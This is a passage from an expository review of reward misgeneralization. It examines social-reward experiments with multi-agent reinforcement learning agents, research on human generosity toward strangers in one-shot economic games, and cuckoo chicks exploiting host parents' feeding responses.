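Group totals also don't show what happens to individuals. In a recorded Clean Up run, three selfish players cleaned the river at the start and left when apples appeared. After training with a lower *s*, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Willis and colleagues treat *s* as a contract under which players actually exchange rewards, so this cleaner would receive some of the others' rewards. If *s* is only a preference, the cleaner learns in the same way but gets only inner reward, and its fitness, measured in apples, would be zero.

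Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma, although it looks like one. A red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it, a green one gives 2 for all players to share, and a blue one gives 3 for everybody except the eater to share. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent gains from eating green ones because its partners will later eat the new ones and share the reward. Lowering *s* slightly reduced the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a social preference may only make learning harder in a game like this, where there is no dilemma to solve.

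### Unfamiliar partners

The agents in these experiments always played with the partners they had trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing agents with partners they have never met. For each of 21 games, the researchers trained a population of agents together. They then stopped the agents' learning and placed some of them in groups with bots trained separately to behave in particular ways, such as always cleaning or never cleaning. The score is the tested agents' average reward, excluding the bots' reward.

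The rules and the map stay the same, so a change in score comes from the new partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) later expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios.

Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms, each in a selfish and a prosocial version. The prosocial agents learned from the average reward of the whole group, which is the same as having *s* = 1/*n*. The table shows scores averaged over the three algorithms.

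| Game | Partners | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Familiar | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| | 3 tested agents, 4 bots that mostly clean | 234.2 | 341.8 |
| | 4 tested agents, 3 bots that never clean | 0.0 | 16.9 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | Familiar | 16.2 | 60.3 |
| | 14 tested agents, 2 greedy bots | 16.1 | 21.5 |
| | 10 tested agents, 6 greedy bots | 16.4 | 9.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Familiar | 7.2 | 20.5 |
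| | 1 tested agent, 7 cooperators | 26.8 | 5.7 |
| | 6 tested agents, 2 defectors | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Chicken | Familiar | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| | 1 tested agent, 7 cooperators | 73.1 | 27.1 |
| Stag Hunt | Familiar | 28.7 | 31.0 |
| | 1 tested agent, 7 cooperators | 32.7 | 18.5 |

In Commons Harvest, the prosocial agents' advantage disappeared as greedy partners became more common. Among themselves, prosocial agents earned almost four times as much as selfish ones. With two greedy bots among sixteen players they were only slightly ahead, and with six they fell behind. The bots could probably take the apples that the prosocial agents left to regrow. Selfish agents earned about 16 in every case because they already ate everything they could.

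In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, selfish agents did much better than prosocial ones when they met cooperators, whom they could exploit. Two defectors among eight players cut the prosocial agents' score in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 20.5 to 6.4.

Clean Up gave the opposite result. Four bots already did the cleaning, so further help was of little use and the tested agents should have eaten apples. The prosocial agents still outscored the selfish ones with two of the three algorithms (380 to 92 and 355 to 281), but not with the third (291 to 331). The selfish agents had earned nothing in training, so they probably had little practice at picking apples. Both kinds of agent did far worse than one trained directly in this scenario for its own reward, which scored 723.

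The bots that never cleaned took advantage of the prosocial agents, whose score fell from 99.4 to 16.9. Selfish agents and an agent trained in the same scenario for its own reward both earned nothing there. A group of four therefore did better when all its members had a prosocial reward than when all had a selfish one, even with three free riders eating the apples. A single selfish agent among three prosocial ones might have earned even more, but Leibo and colleagues did not test such mixtures.

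A low score with new partners does not by itself show that the prosocial reward was at fault. In Stag Hunt, cooperating with a cooperator is best for both players, so a prosocial agent has no reason to act differently from a selfish one. Yet prosocial agents earned only 18.5 among cooperators, while selfish agents earned 32.7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial agents earned 20.5 among familiar partners, who mostly cooperated, but 5.7 among unfamiliar cooperators. Leibo and colleagues found that agents often became too dependent on the habits of the partners they had trained with. This failure of skill could account for much of the prosocial agents' loss.

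In another version of Commons Harvest, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones even with familiar partners, averaging 23.5 against 67.6. Apples in this version grow in rooms that one player can defend, so a selfish agent that controls a room has an incentive to preserve its apples. The prosocial agents may have become "lazy" in the sense described earlier, since they all learned from one group average.

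The prosocial agents kept helping unfamiliar partners, who usually earned more than the partners of selfish agents, except in some games that the prosocial agents had never learned to play well. The prosocial agents themselves often earned less. This fits reward misgeneralization, but a full demonstration would require agents that can learn about new partners during a test, and these agents could not.

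### Abilities and scores in a contest

In a Melting Pot contest, 23 outside teams entered agents meant to cope with unfamiliar partners. The organizers tested the agents in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen, and labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used these labels to estimate an ability profile for each entry. They kept seven abilities that were linked to lower scores when a scenario called for them. They then used a statistical model to estimate the chance that an entry had each ability, along with a "base chance" reflecting how well it did when an ability was not needed. An entry that did well in most scenarios but badly in those that called for reciprocity would get a high base chance and a low estimate for reciprocity.

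Higher-scoring entries had a higher base chance of success, so they did especially well in scenarios that made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, at following conventions and at a skill Tešić and colleagues call "prosocial newcomers". The entries did not differ clearly in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The winning team had written fixed rules for particular games, and the researchers suspect that some teams with learning agents had also specialized in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage.

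If the contest score were a fitness measure, selection could therefore favour agents without strong social abilities. The profiles are rough, though, because few scenarios required some of the abilities, and Tešić and colleagues compared only the entries whose scores the model could predict reasonably well. Reciprocity also doesn't prove a social preference, since an agent may reciprocate only because it has learned that doing so benefits it.

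### Agents that dislike inequality

Edward Hughes and colleagues designed a different kind of social reward in 2018. Their agent keeps a running score of every player's recent rewards, like the scores that Wang and colleagues later fed into their evolved networks. It then learns from:

total reward = own reward − *α* × (average amount by which others are ahead) − *β* × (average amount by which it is ahead of others)

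The weight *α* measures how much an agent dislikes earning less reward than other players, and *β* how much it dislikes earning more. In Clean Up, the dislike of earning more gives an agent a reason to share the cleaning, while in Commons Harvest the dislike of earning less gives it a reason to punish players who take too much.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) compares this agent with a new one that cannot see others' rewards. The new agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do. One version adds a look-ahead, which estimates what each player is about to earn. This version does not treat a player who has just cleaned the river as far behind, because apples will soon grow for that player.

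The researchers trained both kinds of agent in Clean Up groups of different sizes. The table shows the total reward of the group.

| Agents | 3 players | 5 players | 7 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 373 | 248 | 313 |
| Dislike inequality, see others' rewards | 820 | 964 | 345 |
| Dislike inequality, estimate others' rewards with look-ahead | 664 | 1,353 | 1,006 |

For the agents that could see rewards, separate tuning for three and seven players happened to produce the same weights, *α* = 0 and *β* = 0.03, so comparing the two group sizes is close to testing a fixed preference in a larger group. With three players, these agents collected more than twice as much as agents with no social reward. With seven, they did about as well as those without it, although the results varied greatly between runs.

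The researchers suggest that an agent in a larger group can fall behind more players. That cannot explain the decline in Clean Up, because being behind does not reduce the reward of agents with *α* = 0. Another possibility is that agents with accurate information eat too little because they treat a player who has just eaten as far ahead of one who is cleaning. The agents with the look-ahead avoided this mistake and did well with seven players, but their weights also changed with group size.

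Dislike of inequality was far more harmful in Commons Harvest. An agent that dislikes being behind can give up just 1 point to fine a richer player 50, which narrows the gap between them. With seven players, agents that disliked inequality and could see others' rewards averaged a group total of −1,935, compared with 211 for agents with no social reward. A few disastrous runs pulled the average down heavily, but the agents harvested little even in the better runs.

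Benevolence, which rewards an agent when others do well on average, worked better with seven players than with nine. Benevolent agents that could see others' rewards collected a total of 657 in groups of seven, but −2,268 in groups of nine. All but one of the other kinds of agent with a social reward also collapsed in groups of nine, even though the weights had been tuned for that size.

Group size also mattered in Escape Room, a simpler game in which about half the players must lose 1 point to pull a lever so that the rest can leave and earn 10. The researchers tested 16 versions of their agents that estimate others' rewards. At least one version reached the highest possible total at every size from two to twelve players. Seven versions came within 10% of that total with two players, but only two versions did with seven or more. A social reward that works in a small group may therefore need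 changing in a larger one, even when the rules stay much the same.

Another change limited how much of the map agents could see. In the original Clean Up experiment, each agent saw the whole map, and groups of five that estimated rewards with the look-ahead collected a total of 1,353. When each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window, comparable groups collected nothing, despite new tuning and longer training. Their estimates of others' current rewards were still accurate, but the look-ahead, which had helped agents judge inequality when they saw the whole map, now misjudged other players' prospects from an unfamiliar part of it. Removing the look-ahead raised the total to 111. Adding it to agents that could see others' true rewards reduced their total from 573 to zero, though those two groups also had different weights.

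Only one of the study's tests changed the payoffs while keeping every weight at its earlier value. In that test, two of the five Clean Up players earned 2 for each apple instead of 1. An agent that estimated others' rewards had no information about this difference, so it valued every apple at the reward it would have received for eating the apple itself. New agents trained with the old weights still cooperated. In inequality-averse groups that used the look-ahead, the poorest player earned 224, compared with 251 in the original game.

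The players who valued apples more ate about as many as the others and earned about twice as much. Even agents that could see this difference did not correct it. But the change was mild for a social reward, because cleaning the river and sharing the apples still worked well.

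## Human generosity in one-shot anonymous games

Much of the debate about human social preferences concerns generosity to strangers in laboratory games that people play only once.

Players in these games never learn who their partners are. In some experiments, even the experimenter sees only the overall results. A player who gives money away therefore cannot expect repayment or a better reputation, and has no reason to think the partner is a relative.

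Many people give in one-shot games. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, asked several hundred people to make a single decision in a public-goods game with three others. People contributed 40–50% of what they had, even though contributing always lost a player money.

Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, summarize earlier experiments. When one player can send money and the other can then return some, 40–60% of the second players return more if they receive more. In the Ultimatum Game, people very often reject offers below 20% of the total. High stakes make little difference, even in an Indonesian study where players divided the equivalent of three months' income.

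Plenty of people are also selfish. In many of the same experiments, 40–60% of second players return nothing whatever they receive.

### The mismatch hypothesis

According to the mismatch hypothesis, generosity to anonymous strangers is a misfire of motives that evolved for repeated dealings. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, review the argument, which has three premises:

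1. Our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives and long-term partners. They hardly ever dealt with somebody anonymously and only once.
2. In such groups, selfish people risked punishment or the loss of later help. Selection therefore favoured people who enjoyed helping and resented cheats.
3. A laboratory game sets off the same feelings, although nobody in it can repay a kindness later or spread word of a selfish act.

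If all three premises hold, generosity in these games is a case of reward misgeneralization. Fehr and Henrich, who reject this hypothesis, point out that if it were true, selection should be making generous people rarer wherever one-shot encounters have become common, a prediction that laboratory games cannot test.

Fehr and Henrich mainly object that people can tell one-shot games from repeated ones. In one public-goods experiment where players could punish one another, they contributed 95% of their money when they stayed in the same group, but 60–70% when they played only once. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, add that people distinguish games likely to continue from those that will probably end soon.

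These results rule out a motive that is equally strong in every game, but they do not explain why people still contribute 60–70% in a one-shot game. A motive to cooperate can be stronger when people expect future dealings and still be fairly strong when they do not.

Fehr and Henrich also compare people with other primates. Many primates live in small groups and repeatedly meet the same unrelated individuals, but they cooperate far less than people do. In zoos they often live in much larger groups than in the wild, yet they do not start cooperating by mistake. Small groups alone therefore cannot have produced human generosity. The comparison is weaker evidence against a misfire, because an animal with no strong motive to cooperate has little that could misfire.

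### How often ancestral people met strangers

The first premise is hard to check because conversations and shared meals leave few traces, so researchers rely largely on evidence from recent hunter-gatherers. *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers* describes prehistoric bands of 20 to 40 people that belonged to larger regional groups. People from different bands in the same region had more contact with each other than with people from elsewhere.

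Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, measured contact between bands among the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania. They asked adults about randomly chosen people of the same sex from across the tribe. The questions covered life before peaceful contact with outsiders in the 1970s for the Ache, and the previous seven years for the Hadza.

| | Ache | Hadza |
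|---|---|---|
| People in the study population | 560 | 950 |
| Pairs that had ever talked in the period | 87% | 40% |
| Pairs that had shared meat | 87% | 26% |
| Estimated chance that a pair talks in a given year | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Men a man talks with in a lifetime (estimate) | 290 | 427 |

Hill and colleagues estimate that a forager's social world includes about a thousand people, counting women and children, so foragers do not live in tiny closed bands. A male chimpanzee, by contrast, interacts with only about 21 other males in his life.

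But a forager probably saw most of these thousand people more than once. Two foragers who reached adulthood together could expect to both be alive for about 27 more years. If contacts happen at a constant rate, as Hill and colleagues assume, two Hadza adults have a 72% chance of talking at least once in the next ten years.

The interviews covered only members of the same tribe. *Prehistoric Perspectives on "Others" and "Strangers"* distinguishes "others", unrelated people within a mating network of several hundred people, from "strangers" outside it. Hill and colleagues counted only "others". Both tribes also had hostile neighbours and no long-distance trade, so foragers elsewhere may have met more outsiders. Raihani and Bshary mention trade and feuds as occasions when people probably dealt with someone they did not expect to see again.

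Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that the stakes matter as well. Two people may meet every week but have only one chance in their lives to save or betray each other, and that choice is effectively a one-shot game.

The evidence therefore suggests that a forager who met a stranger could seldom be sure they would never meet again, though it does not establish that one-shot encounters were rare.

### Why generosity can be a good bet

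In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) built a model on this uncertainty about whether an encounter will be repeated. The model does not require one-shot encounters to be rare, and in the main examples they make up half of all encounters.

In each generation, 500 agents formed random pairs and played a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the main examples, cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. Half of the pairs played a single round, and the others played 5 or 10 rounds on average. Agents did not know which kind of game they were in. Each saw only a number, called the cue, which represented all the hints a person might have, such as a familiar accent or being far from home. Cues tended to be higher in repeated games, but the two ranges overlapped.

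Each agent could play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, or defect in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs for 10,000 generations.

In the first set of simulations, every agent used its cue and the true share of one-shot games to judge correctly which kind of game was more likely. Selection acted only on what agents did with this judgement. At the start, agents almost never cooperated when they judged a game to be one-shot. The table shows what evolved.

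| Distance between average cues (standard deviations) | Average length of repeated games | Chance that a "one-shot" judgement is wrong | Cooperation after a "one-shot" judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 rounds | 16% | 87% |
| 2 | 10 rounds | 16% | 96% |
| 3 | 10 rounds | 7% | 47% |

In the second set, agents always acted on their judgement, and selection changed how much evidence they needed to judge a game repeated. They evolved to need very little. With cues 2 standard deviations apart, they cooperated in about 60% of the games that were actually one-shot and defected in only 1% of the repeated ones.

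The reason is that the two possible errors have very different costs. An agent that cooperates in a one-shot game loses 1. Suppose instead that the game has ten rounds and the partner plays tit-for-tat. Two cooperators earn 20 each. A defector earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so defecting costs it 17. With such a partner, cooperating is the better bet when:

chance that the game is repeated > cost / ((rounds − 1) × (benefit − cost))

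This threshold is 1/18, or about 5.6%, for ten rounds and 12.5% for five. The agents nearly always cooperated when the chance of repetition was 16%, which is above both thresholds. Cooperation reached only 47% when the chance was 7%, possibly because that is barely above the ten-round threshold.

On this account, a generous agent loses a little in most of its one-shot games, but a more suspicious agent would lose more by mistaking repeated games for one-shot games. Delton and colleagues conclude that generosity to apparent strangers should usually evolve wherever reciprocity does.

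None of this requires a social preference. An agent that cared only about its own expected payoff would make the same bet. But selection may have produced the behaviour through a liking for generosity, and Delton and colleagues suggest that human motives may work this way. A calculating agent and a generous one would act alike in the original environment and differently when the chance of repetition fell.

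Suppose it falls to 1% and everything else stays the same. Each act of cooperation then loses 0.82 on average. A calculating agent that learns this will stop cooperating, but one that likes being generous may continue, even though its generosity is now a mistake. A participant who fully believes the experimenter's promise of a one-shot game is in this position, though one who half suspects that the other players live nearby may still be making a reasonable bet by cooperating.

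Delton and colleagues did not test evolved agents in a world full of strangers, and their agents could not learn during their lives. The loss such agents would incur there follows from the model's payoffs.

### Partners who forgive

In a reply described by Raihani and Bshary, Matthew Zefferman argued that the result depends on allowing only two strategies. An agent that starts by defecting must keep defecting, even when the game turns out to be repeated. Its partner plays tit-for-tat and returns to cooperation only if the other cooperates first. The two therefore never cooperate again after an early defection, which is why the error is so damaging.

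Suppose an agent defects in the first round but cooperates from then on if the game continues. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game, it earns 3, loses 1 when its partner retaliates, and then earns 2 in each remaining round. Its total is 18, compared with 20 for an agent that cooperated from the start. Defecting first now lowers its total by 2 instead of 17, so cooperating at once is better only if the chance of repetition is above one third. If the partner overlooks the first defection, the agent earns 21, and defecting first is better in both kinds of game.

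When Zefferman's simulations included repentant and forgiving strategies, the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-shot games shrank greatly, and in some cases selection worked against cooperation. Akdeniz and van Veelen raise the same difficulty, noting that an agent can defect first and start cooperating once it finds that the game is repeated.

Delton and colleagues had tested one other strategy, which stops cooperating for good after a single defection. They chose it to see whether cooperation would survive accidental defections, and it did. But this strategy is even less forgiving than tit-for-tat, so the test does not answer Zefferman's objection.

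Which model is more realistic depends on how people treat someone who starts out selfishly and then changes. If people usually end the relationship, a first defection loses the defector as much as Delton and colleagues assumed.

Zefferman's own explanation is that people learn the cooperative norms of their community. An adult who has learned to be helpful will then help strangers too, without having inherited a special motive to do so.

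### Habits carried from one game to another

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether experience in one environment changes how people treat strangers in another. In their first experiment, 96 people at Harvard played a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners. Chance decided after each round whether a pair would go on. Each person played in one of two environments:

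| | Cooperative environment | Uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Payoff from mutual cooperation | 4 | 4 |
| Payoff from defecting on a cooperator | 5 | 6 |
| Payoff from mutual defection | 1 | 1 |
| Immediate gain from defecting on a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Expected later loss if cooperation ends | 21 | 0.43 |

Players earned more by cooperating in the first environment and by defecting in the second, and they learned to act accordingly. Each player made a little over 50 decisions. The researchers gave people in the uncooperative environment more money at the start so that those in the cooperative one would not finish richer.

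Everybody then played the same one-shot games with anonymous partners. They learned nothing about how a partner had behaved before. Those who came from the cooperative environment gave more:

| Decision | After cooperative environment | After uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Share given away in the Dictator Game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share returned to a partner who had sent money | 33.7% | 22.1% |
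| Share given away in an online Dictator Game | 27.4% | 16.5% |

People may give more because they expect more from others, but the receiver in a Dictator Game does nothing, so those expectations are irrelevant. Players may also have concluded that the other participants were nice people who deserved a gift. The online experiment made this less likely, because its 237 players knew that the receivers had taken no part in the earlier games, and the difference was still large.

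Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that the first stage probably changed people's preferences. They also gave everyone three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The environment had a clear effect on the 65 people who made at least one mistake, but no clear effect on the 31 who made none. This fits their view that people carry over intuitive habits, which careful thinkers override. The result doesn't settle whether the first stage changed what people wanted or only what they did without thinking.

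In a second experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment were more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards somebody else. This looks more like a norm than a habit of choosing "cooperate", because the punishment games required a different kind of action.

The carry-over resembles reward misgeneralization, though here learning, rather than selection, shaped the behavior. Behavior that earned people money in the first stage lost them money in the second, but the loss was small. The difference in the laboratory Dictator Game was worth 44 cents, and only one of the one-shot games counted for payment. Comparing the two environments also doesn't show whether one made people kinder or the other made them meaner.

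The whole process took place within one laboratory session and involved no inheritance, so the experiment cannot show that selection adapted human motives to repeated dealings. It does show that part of people's generosity to strangers depends on recent experience, which a fixed inborn weight on other people's payoffs would not explain.

### Norms across societies

If people carry habits over from daily life, people from societies with different institutions should behave differently in the laboratory. Consistent with this, Peysakhovich and Rand cite comparisons showing that people cooperate more in one-shot games in societies with a stronger rule of law, and in societies where people depend more on buying and selling (greater market integration). Somebody who regularly trades with people outside the family may learn that dealing fairly benefits them, and keep doing so out of habit in a one-shot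 game where it brings no benefit.

A correlation between markets and fairness cannot establish that markets make people fairer to strangers, because markets may also grow more easily where people are already fair to them. Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment adds evidence that institutions can influence generosity, but it tested that influence within an hour rather than over a childhood.

Raihani and Bshary are more sceptical of cultural explanations. Many early comparisons sampled only one or a few communities from each society. Later studies found that communities within one society can differ about as much as whole societies do, and that local population and ecology explain some of these differences. This makes the differences between societies weaker evidence for large cultural groups with distinct norms, though it does not rule out learning, since people could learn from their village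 as well as from their nation.

People in many countries still reject positive offers in the Ultimatum Game. Fehr and Henrich list Israel, Japan, Russia, Indonesia, the United States and many European countries among them. A plausible explanation is that people in all these countries are able to care about fairness and that experience affects how strongly they act on it. The games do not show how much of this shared ability is inherited.

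### Competition between groups

Cultural group selection explains generosity through competition between groups with different learned norms. Groups differ in how much their norms demand of members, and newcomers adopt the local norms, so the differences survive migration. Groups with cooperative norms do better in war or famine, and so they spread. Over time, this could also favour people born with a readiness to cooperate within their group. Gintis, Henrich and colleagues (2008), in *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality*, regard morality as an adaptation that raised fitness, not a by-product of self-interested reciprocity.

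Raihani and Bshary list several objections. In some models, a tendency to copy the majority makes it harder for helping to evolve. People also do not copy blindly when doing so would leave them worse off. Finally, group selection should favour helping members of one's own group, but players in an anonymous game have no obvious reason to think their partners belong to it.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated repeated interactions and group competition, separately and together. Agents lived in groups of 24, and 8 or 16 members of each group migrated every generation. In each interaction, one agent could send its partner any part of its endowment, and the partner could then send something back. The model doubled every transfer. A strategy consisted of a first transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer.

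With repeated interactions alone, cooperation evolved if the rules were simple. It collapsed when agents could also use what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, which answers small transfers with larger ones and large transfers with smaller ones. The collapse went through several steps:

1. Generous agents that raised low transfers spread through the population.
2. Once everybody gave nearly everything, it no longer mattered exactly how an agent would answer a small transfer, so the rules drifted at random.
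3. Some of the drifted rules were open to exploitation by ambiguous agents, which invaded.
4. Agents that always returned less than they received then replaced the ambiguous ones, and cooperation disappeared.

The collapse happened even when pairs interacted 1,000 times. This is a more basic problem for the mismatch hypothesis than the one Zefferman raised. If repeated interactions could not sustain cooperation among our ancestors, they could not have produced a cooperative motive that now carries over to one-shot games.

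Competition between groups did little better by itself. It supported cooperation only when migration was low, the richer group almost always won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. Combined with repeated interactions, it produced cooperation under a much wider range of conditions. Repeated interactions made generous reciprocity profitable, and competition removed groups in which generous reciprocity had begun to decay. This worked even though only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups.

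These agents could remember only the partner's last move and could not leave a bad partner. Efferson and colleagues cite other models in which longer memories also undermine cooperation, but the freedom to leave might help cooperation. Their result weakens the claim that repeated dealings alone explain generosity in one-shot games, but does not settle the question.

The combined model also makes the distinctive prediction that people will begin generously with members of their own group and answer each transfer with a larger one. With outsiders, they will begin with little and return less than they receive. Efferson and colleagues tested this in a one-shot game with members of the Ngenika and Perepka groups in Papua New Guinea, about 70 people in each role, and found both patterns.

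Neither of the separate models reliably predicts that pattern. But the players were adults who had grown up in these groups and could have learned whom to trust. The experiment shows how they treat insiders and outsiders, and the model describes one history that could have led to that behavior.

Even if the combined model is right, generosity in a laboratory may be a misfire. An anonymous gift in Papua New Guinea or Innsbruck does not help the giver's group compete with other groups. Competition between groups can help a motive evolve even if acting on that motive is not always adaptive.

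### Reputation, partner choice and commitment

Other explanations don't require competition between groups. People give more in public than in private, and gossip can spread word of a selfish act to people who didn't see it. Delton and colleagues suggest that their argument about repeated games also applies here. People can't be certain that they are unobserved, and damaging their reputation may be much worse for them than being kind unnecessarily. In experiments, people who saw pictures of eyes were sometimes more generous, which gave this idea some support, but Raihani and Bshary report that they and other researchers failed to replicate the effect.

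Generosity can also help people find good partners. Helping a stranger can show whether the stranger will help in return, and a person who gets no help may look for another partner. Someone who refuses to help then loses the chance of a good relationship, even if nobody retaliates. This would explain why people hold doors open for strangers but do not hand them $100 bills, since a small favour tests a stranger without giving up much. In most laboratory games, however, players cannot choose their partners or keep them afterwards.

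Akdeniz and van Veelen favour commitment as an explanation, the idea behind Robert Frank's work on visible preferences. They argue that theories of cooperation do not explain why people reject low offers in the Ultimatum Game, since a rejection leaves both players with less. Being known to reject such offers does help a player, as in Güth and Napel's model. The anger that makes the threat believable would remain in an anonymous game, where nobody knows about it in advance and acting on it only loses money.

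Raihani and Bshary compare six explanations for generosity and ask whether helping in an anonymous one-shot game is adaptive under each. They answer no for five, including partner choice and uncertainty about repetition, and "maybe" for competition between groups. The dispute is therefore more about which past environment made such generosity beneficial, and whether people inherited the motive or learned it, than about whether it is beneficial in the laboratory.

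### Telling the hypotheses apart

One useful experiment would have strangers start a game they believe is one-shot, then let some pairs keep playing. If partners rarely forgive someone who began by defecting, a first defection harms the defector as much as it does in the model of Delton and colleagues. If they readily forgive, Zefferman's objection is stronger. Raihani and Bshary call for this kind of evidence.

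Changing the payoffs can show what kind of motive people have. Struwe and colleagues doubled each player's return from a contributed token, from 0.4 to 0.8. In the earlier public-goods formula, an agent contributes when this return is higher than *s*, the weight on its own payoff, so everyone with an *s* between 0.4 and 0.8 should have started to contribute. Instead, the average contribution fell by 0.7 percentage points, effectively no change, in a sample large enough to detect a change of about 8 points. Players also did not expect others to contribute more.

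People in this game seem to have followed something like a rule about how much it is decent to give. This fits learned norms or a general habit of generosity better than a fixed weight on others' payoffs. But in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, where people can only cooperate or defect, cooperation does rise with its benefits, so the finding may not hold beyond games where people choose how much to contribute.

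Group labels offer another test. If repeated dealings combined with group competition shaped human motives, the pattern from Papua New Guinea should appear in many societies, including those where the groups concerned have no recent history of conflict. If people instead learn whom to favour, the pattern should depend on local relations between groups and change when those relations change.

Studying people with long experience of real one-shot games would help to separate inherited motives from learned ones. In Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, people gave 9.5% in the Dictator Game after about 50 rounds in an uncooperative environment. If months of experience with one-shot games reduced this to almost nothing, habit would explain most of the generosity. If some giving persisted in people from very different societies, that would point to an inherited motive.

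Even if the motive is inherited, it is a case of reward misgeneralization only if it also reduces fitness. To show that it does, researchers would have to test whether people who are more generous to strangers leave fewer descendants in a society where most encounters with strangers are one-shot. They would also have to separate the effect of generosity from the effects of wealth, health and family size, and count the friends and partners that generous people gain outside the laboratory.

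## Parental care exploited by other species

Lost fitness is easier to measure in birds that raise another species' young, because researchers can count the eggs and chicks. In brood parasitism, a bird lays its eggs in the nest of another species, the host, which then raises the young.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female common cuckoo takes one egg from the nest of a small songbird, such as a reed warbler, and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her egg usually hatches first. Within hours the chick, still naked and blind, pushes out the other eggs and any chicks, so the hosts raise none of their own young from that nest. They feed the cuckoo for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight.

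### The cues that bring food

Nestlings beg by opening brightly coloured mouths and calling. Where there are no brood parasites, a chick begging in the nest is nearly always the parents' own, and more open mouths and faster calling usually mean more chicks or hungrier ones. Parents that respond by bringing more food therefore feed their own young well without having to recognize them. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that reed warblers set their feeding rate by combining what they see and hear.

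A lone cuckoo chick needs as much food as a whole brood but has only one mouth to show. In experiments published in 1998, Davies, Kilner and Noble investigated how it gets enough. They first tested whether size was sufficient by replacing a reed warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. They then played begging calls from loudspeakers by the nest.

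| Chicks in the nest | Calls played | How much the parents fed them |
|---|---|---|
| One cuckoo | None | About as much as four reed warbler chicks |
| One blackbird or thrush | None | About as much as one reed warbler chick |
| One blackbird or thrush | Cuckoo | As much as a cuckoo |
| One blackbird or thrush | Reed warbler brood | As much as a cuckoo |
| Reed warbler brood | One reed warbler chick | No more than usual |
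| Reed warbler brood | Cuckoo or reed warbler brood | More than usual |

A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, and a whole brood about 3.6 times. A cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times a second, while a blackbird or thrush chick calls only about once. The cuckoo's rapid calling apparently makes up for its having one mouth instead of a brood's several.

Davies notes that reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick only about as much as an average brood of their own, although they can work harder for a while if their brood grows. A chick that demanded more might depend on a feeding rate its hosts could not sustain. In *Food Provisioning and Body Mass of Nestling Meadow Pipits and Cuckoos*, van Oosten (2023) reports that meadow pipits bring a cuckoo fewer meals an hour than they bring their own broods. The cuckoo still ends up heavier than the whole brood, perhaps because its meals are larger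 or because it needs less energy to keep warm.

The same calls do not work on every species. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings for an hour at a time beside the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely parasitize. Both parents fed their chicks less often when they heard cuckoo chicks raised by reed warblers than when they heard swallow chicks or no recording. The cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow ones, but this cannot explain why the parents fed their chicks less often than when no recording was played.

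Other parasites may use different cues. Honeyguide chicks in Africa get as much food as a whole host brood, but Blair (2024) found in *Begging Call Mimicry and Host Manipulation by Brood-Parasitic Honeyguides* that they sound like a single host chick, so how they get the extra food is still unclear. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, can adjust its calls to its foster parents. Its newly hatched chicks sound like fairy-wrens, their usual hosts, but *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that chicks that researchers moved to thornbill nests gradually came to sound like thornbills.

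### What the parents are pursuing

Reed warblers that feed a cuckoo chick meet two conditions for reward misgeneralization fairly well, because they are skilled at feeding it and their fitness from that nest is zero. Davies points out that abandoning the nest and starting another would give them at least some chance of raising their own young.

It is less certain that the host parents are pursuing an evolved reward. They may find it rewarding to feed any chick that begs in their nest, in which case the cuckoo gives them the reward without the descendants that used to come with it. Or they may care only about their own young and mistake the cuckoo for one of them. Begging might also trigger feeding as a reflex, with no reward involved. All three explanations predict the results of the playback experiments.

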